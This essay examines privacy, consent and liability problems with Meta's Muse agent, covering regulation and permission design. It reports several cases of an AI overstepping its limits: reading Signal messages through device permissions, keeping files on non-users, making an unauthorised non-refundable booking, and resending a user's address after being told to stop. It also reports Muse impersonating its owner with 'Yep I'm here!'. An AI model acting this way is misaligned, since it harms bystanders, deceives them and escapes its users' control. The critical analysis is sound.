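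In November, the dispute turned to messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A Meta employee wrote in an internal post that Muse, running on her own phone, had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote, adding that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall anyone asking her for it. Similar messages from Muse about apps he hadn't connected had surprised a colleague. He found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones, Paul reported.

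Reuters then tried to reproduce what the employee had seen, with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices:

| Device | What happened | Permission Muse used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Android phone | Muse retrieved the message text | Access to notifications |
| Apple laptop | Muse retrieved the message text | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
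| iPhone | The request failed | None |

On the first two devices, Muse bypassed the Connector tool and used permissions it had received during setup. On the laptop, these included Apple's accessibility settings. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that Muse did not break Signal's encryption. A phone has to decrypt a message so its owner can read it, and an agent with the right permission can then read it too.

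The tests show that Muse could read Signal messages when a user asked it to. The employee complained that it read them without being asked, and the only evidence for that is her post and her colleague's similar experience.

Meta answered that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In Ma (2026), *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation,'* Meta said that Android users must opt in to notification access, which many kinds of apps request. Mac users, it said, must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice in a settings window. Meta also said that its employees and the public use different versions of Muse.

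That last point might explain why the colleague found notification access on by default. It does not explain the Reuters tests unless the testers also had a staff version, and nothing in the reports suggests that they did.

Both sides may be telling the truth about what happened on the screen. The employee may have allowed notifications during setup, perhaps to let Muse remind her of things, without realising that this included the text of private chats. The disagreement is about whether permission to use a tool covers everything the tool can access. Meta's own design suggests it shouldn't, because if users choose apps one by one in Connector, a person who leaves Signal off the list has good reason to think Muse can't read it.

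Meta could have enforced that boundary in software. A filter between the phone's notifications and the model could pass on only those from connected apps, so the model would never receive the sister's message. The filter would work even if the model misunderstood its instructions.

Apple changed the permissions instead. In early October it promised that people would be able to grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action", Nellis reported. It updated the Mac's operating system in the week of the Reuters story, and Bot Mutiny says the update restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions meant for agents. An operating system can apply one rule to every company's agent, which may help users more than a separate promise from each maker. However, Apple's update did not apply to Android phones.

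### People who never installed the agent

The sister in this story is a bystander. She chose an encrypted service, but another company's software read her message because of a setting on somebody else's phone. Signal's president similarly warns in Whittaker (2026), *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, that AI assistants endanger the privacy of everyone in a conversation.

Group chats make this worse even when few people have the agent. If 1% of people have an agent that reads their messages, the chance that at least one of the 20 other members of a chat has it is about 18%. If 10% have one, the chance is about 88%. Friends tend to use the same products, so some groups will have several agents and others none. A member who wants to keep agents out would need all 20 others to agree.

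Muse also keeps notes about people who have never used it. TIME found that every hour it updates files on people its user has mentioned or exchanged messages with, recording how they met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Wired report that Muse's instructions call for a "page for every person in the user's life".

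Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It said that Muse remembers information about others that its user chooses to share, and that the user can tell it to forget things. This gives the user real control, but a friend whose information is on file may not know the file exists, and Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that non-users have no way to opt out.

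A bystander can lose more than privacy. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that in September, tech reviewer Matt Robb let Muse handle buyers for a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave a buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. The buyer drove to the building in Toronto with his wife and daughter. When he wrote that he was outside, Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't at home.

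Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* notes that the buyer had no reason to think he was dealing with software, because the messages came from Robb's account and were written in the first person. Robb had given the address as the pickup location, so Meta could argue that he had authorised Muse to share it. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, but the buyer had not agreed to anything in either case.

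Asking every bystander first would be impractical. An inbox agent can't get the supplier's permission to read an email before the email arrives, and people have long let secretaries read their post. But an agent may also write an hourly report on every correspondent and store it on another company's computers, which a secretary doesn't usually do.

So a company should protect bystanders by limiting what its agent may do to them. The agent can say that it is an AI when it writes to someone, and never claim to be physically present somewhere. It can keep facts about other people only as long as it needs them for a task. The company can also let anyone register an email address or phone number that its agents should not contact or keep a file on. It could store the list as scrambled codes, as with the old email logs, so that the list wouldn't become a directory of people who value their privacy.

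Businesses already have more power to refuse than individuals do. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive has said the bank won't let agents act in customers' accounts, and that Amazon keeps Muse from shopping on its site. Signal now blocks screenshots by default on iPhones with the latest operating system, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Whittaker calls this incomplete. Signal can't yet offer the block on Macs, and it may not stop an agent from reading notifications. Users can also turn it off, which exposes their contacts too. Whittaker wants operating systems to give every developer a simple way to exclude an app from AI access, including access through notifications.

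Someone who is blind or can't type might want an agent to read Signal messages aloud, and a developer that blocks all agents would prevent this. The sender and the recipient have different interests here, and the developer that blocks agents for everyone has put the sender's first.

### What does EU law require for tests on the public?

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act set detailed rules on consent to AI tests, but they cover only high-risk systems in fields listed in an annex to the Act, such as employment. The rules let a developer test such a system in the real world before it meets all the requirements for sale.

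The developer must first send a test plan to the national regulator and get its approval. In countries that allow it, 30 days without a reply count as approval. The test may last up to six months and be extended once for six months. Before taking part, people must receive a clear explanation of the test's purpose, its length, any inconvenience it may cause, and their rights. They must then give their consent, which the developer must date and document. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

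Consent is only one of the conditions, and someone who signs the consent form keeps the protection of the others. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer must report serious incidents and remains liable under ordinary law for any damage.

The rules would do little for most users of the products described here, because an ordinary inbox agent normally isn't high-risk. A commercial launch to a first group of customers also isn't a test in this sense, because the Act treats it as placing the product on the market. If a developer tested an agent that ranks job applicants, the applicants as well as the employer would presumably have to consent, a right that the inbox agent's supplier lacks.

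The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles, but the EU has postponed the main duties on high-risk systems. For now, developers therefore have little reason to apply for permission to test without meeting those duties.

### When should the agent ask?

Users can judge a permission request more easily when it comes at the point where a task needs the access. At setup, "Allow access to your calendar?" is an abstract question. If the agent asks when the supplier proposes Thursday, the user can see what the agent would check and why. The user might then grant access once, for this supplier, or permanently. Asking during the task would also have helped the Meta employee, because she would have learned from a request to read Signal that Muse could read it.

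But people stop reading requests if they get too many. Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, and that Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue". The percentage alone doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the requests may have been fine. To check whether users are paying attention, a company could occasionally insert a harmless request that any attentive user would refuse.

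Users can catch more of an agent's mistakes if it asks for approval less often. In an invented example, an agent performs 100 actions a day. If it asks about all of them, its user might notice 30% of the bad ones. If it asks about only the five riskiest, the user might read properly and notice 90% of the bad ones among those five. If the five include 80% of all bad actions, the user stops 72% of them. With these numbers, asking about only five actions works better as long as those five include more than a third of the bad actions.

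Some actions belong on that list however often they occur. Constantin (2026), in *'An extreme privacy violation'*, reports that one Meta employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The agent could make a booking with free cancellation and send a notice afterwards, but it should ask before making one that nobody can cancel.

Companies often let an administrator agree for all employees, as when OpenAI turns on dots by default for Enterprise customers. An administrator may understand the security risks better than most employees and can sign a contract that protects them. But employees may have private messages in their work accounts, and some would find it hard to tell their boss they don't want an agent. For this reason, European data protection regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to an employer's request.

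GitLab keeps experimental features off until someone turns them on, which is a better default for organisations than OpenAI's. The administrator could make the agent available, and each employee could then decide whether to connect a mailbox. The case for turning a feature on by default is stronger when the feature only adds protection, such as a new check on payments, because people who never open the settings would otherwise go without it.

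### Who pays for the agent's mistakes?

Paul reports that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what it does. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that the industry doesn't need common safety standards, because companies already want to earn customers' trust and avoid legal risks. Terms like these weaken the legal incentive. They also make users responsible for agent actions they may not have seen, such as inviting a stranger to their home.

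Meta revised its UK terms for Muse in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law there, before launching the agent in the UK in November, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The authority did not publish details of the changes, but Bambridge (2026), *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the UK and US terms and found that Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK. The rollout by country therefore gave a regulator the chance to bargain before the product arrived, while Americans had been using Muse under weaker terms since September.

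Early users have a particular claim to compensation, because they run into faults that the company will fix before later users arrive. Some also pay extra for early access, as the first personal users of dots did. A promise to repay their losses can be cheap during a canary release. If a fault costs one in every 10,000 users $500 a week, repaying everyone affected among 100,000 users costs $5,000 a week, or five cents per user. Among 10 million users, it costs $500,000 a week, which gives the company a reason to fix the fault before expanding the release.

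Repayment also improves monitoring, because people who want their money back will report mistakes they might otherwise ignore. Some claims will be false, but the company can check them against the agent's trajectory. Paying people to join is riskier, because the offer appeals most to those who can least afford a serious loss. The promise of repayment should also cover bystanders, who took the same risk without getting the product. For example, the family who drove to buy a keyboard would have a modest claim for the wasted trip.

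Neither money nor a well-written consent form can repair every harm. Users can accept a risk only if someone can describe it, and after a week without a serious accident among 100,000 users, the company still can't rule out 300 a week among 10 million. It could tell users this, but even those who understood the number couldn't use it to prevent an accident. Agreeing to let an agent read email also doesn't make the agent better at resisting instructions that a stranger hides there.

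An agent may also ignore a user who says no. Robb says that after the failed sale, he told Muse to stop giving out his address, but it sent the address again when friends tested it at his request.
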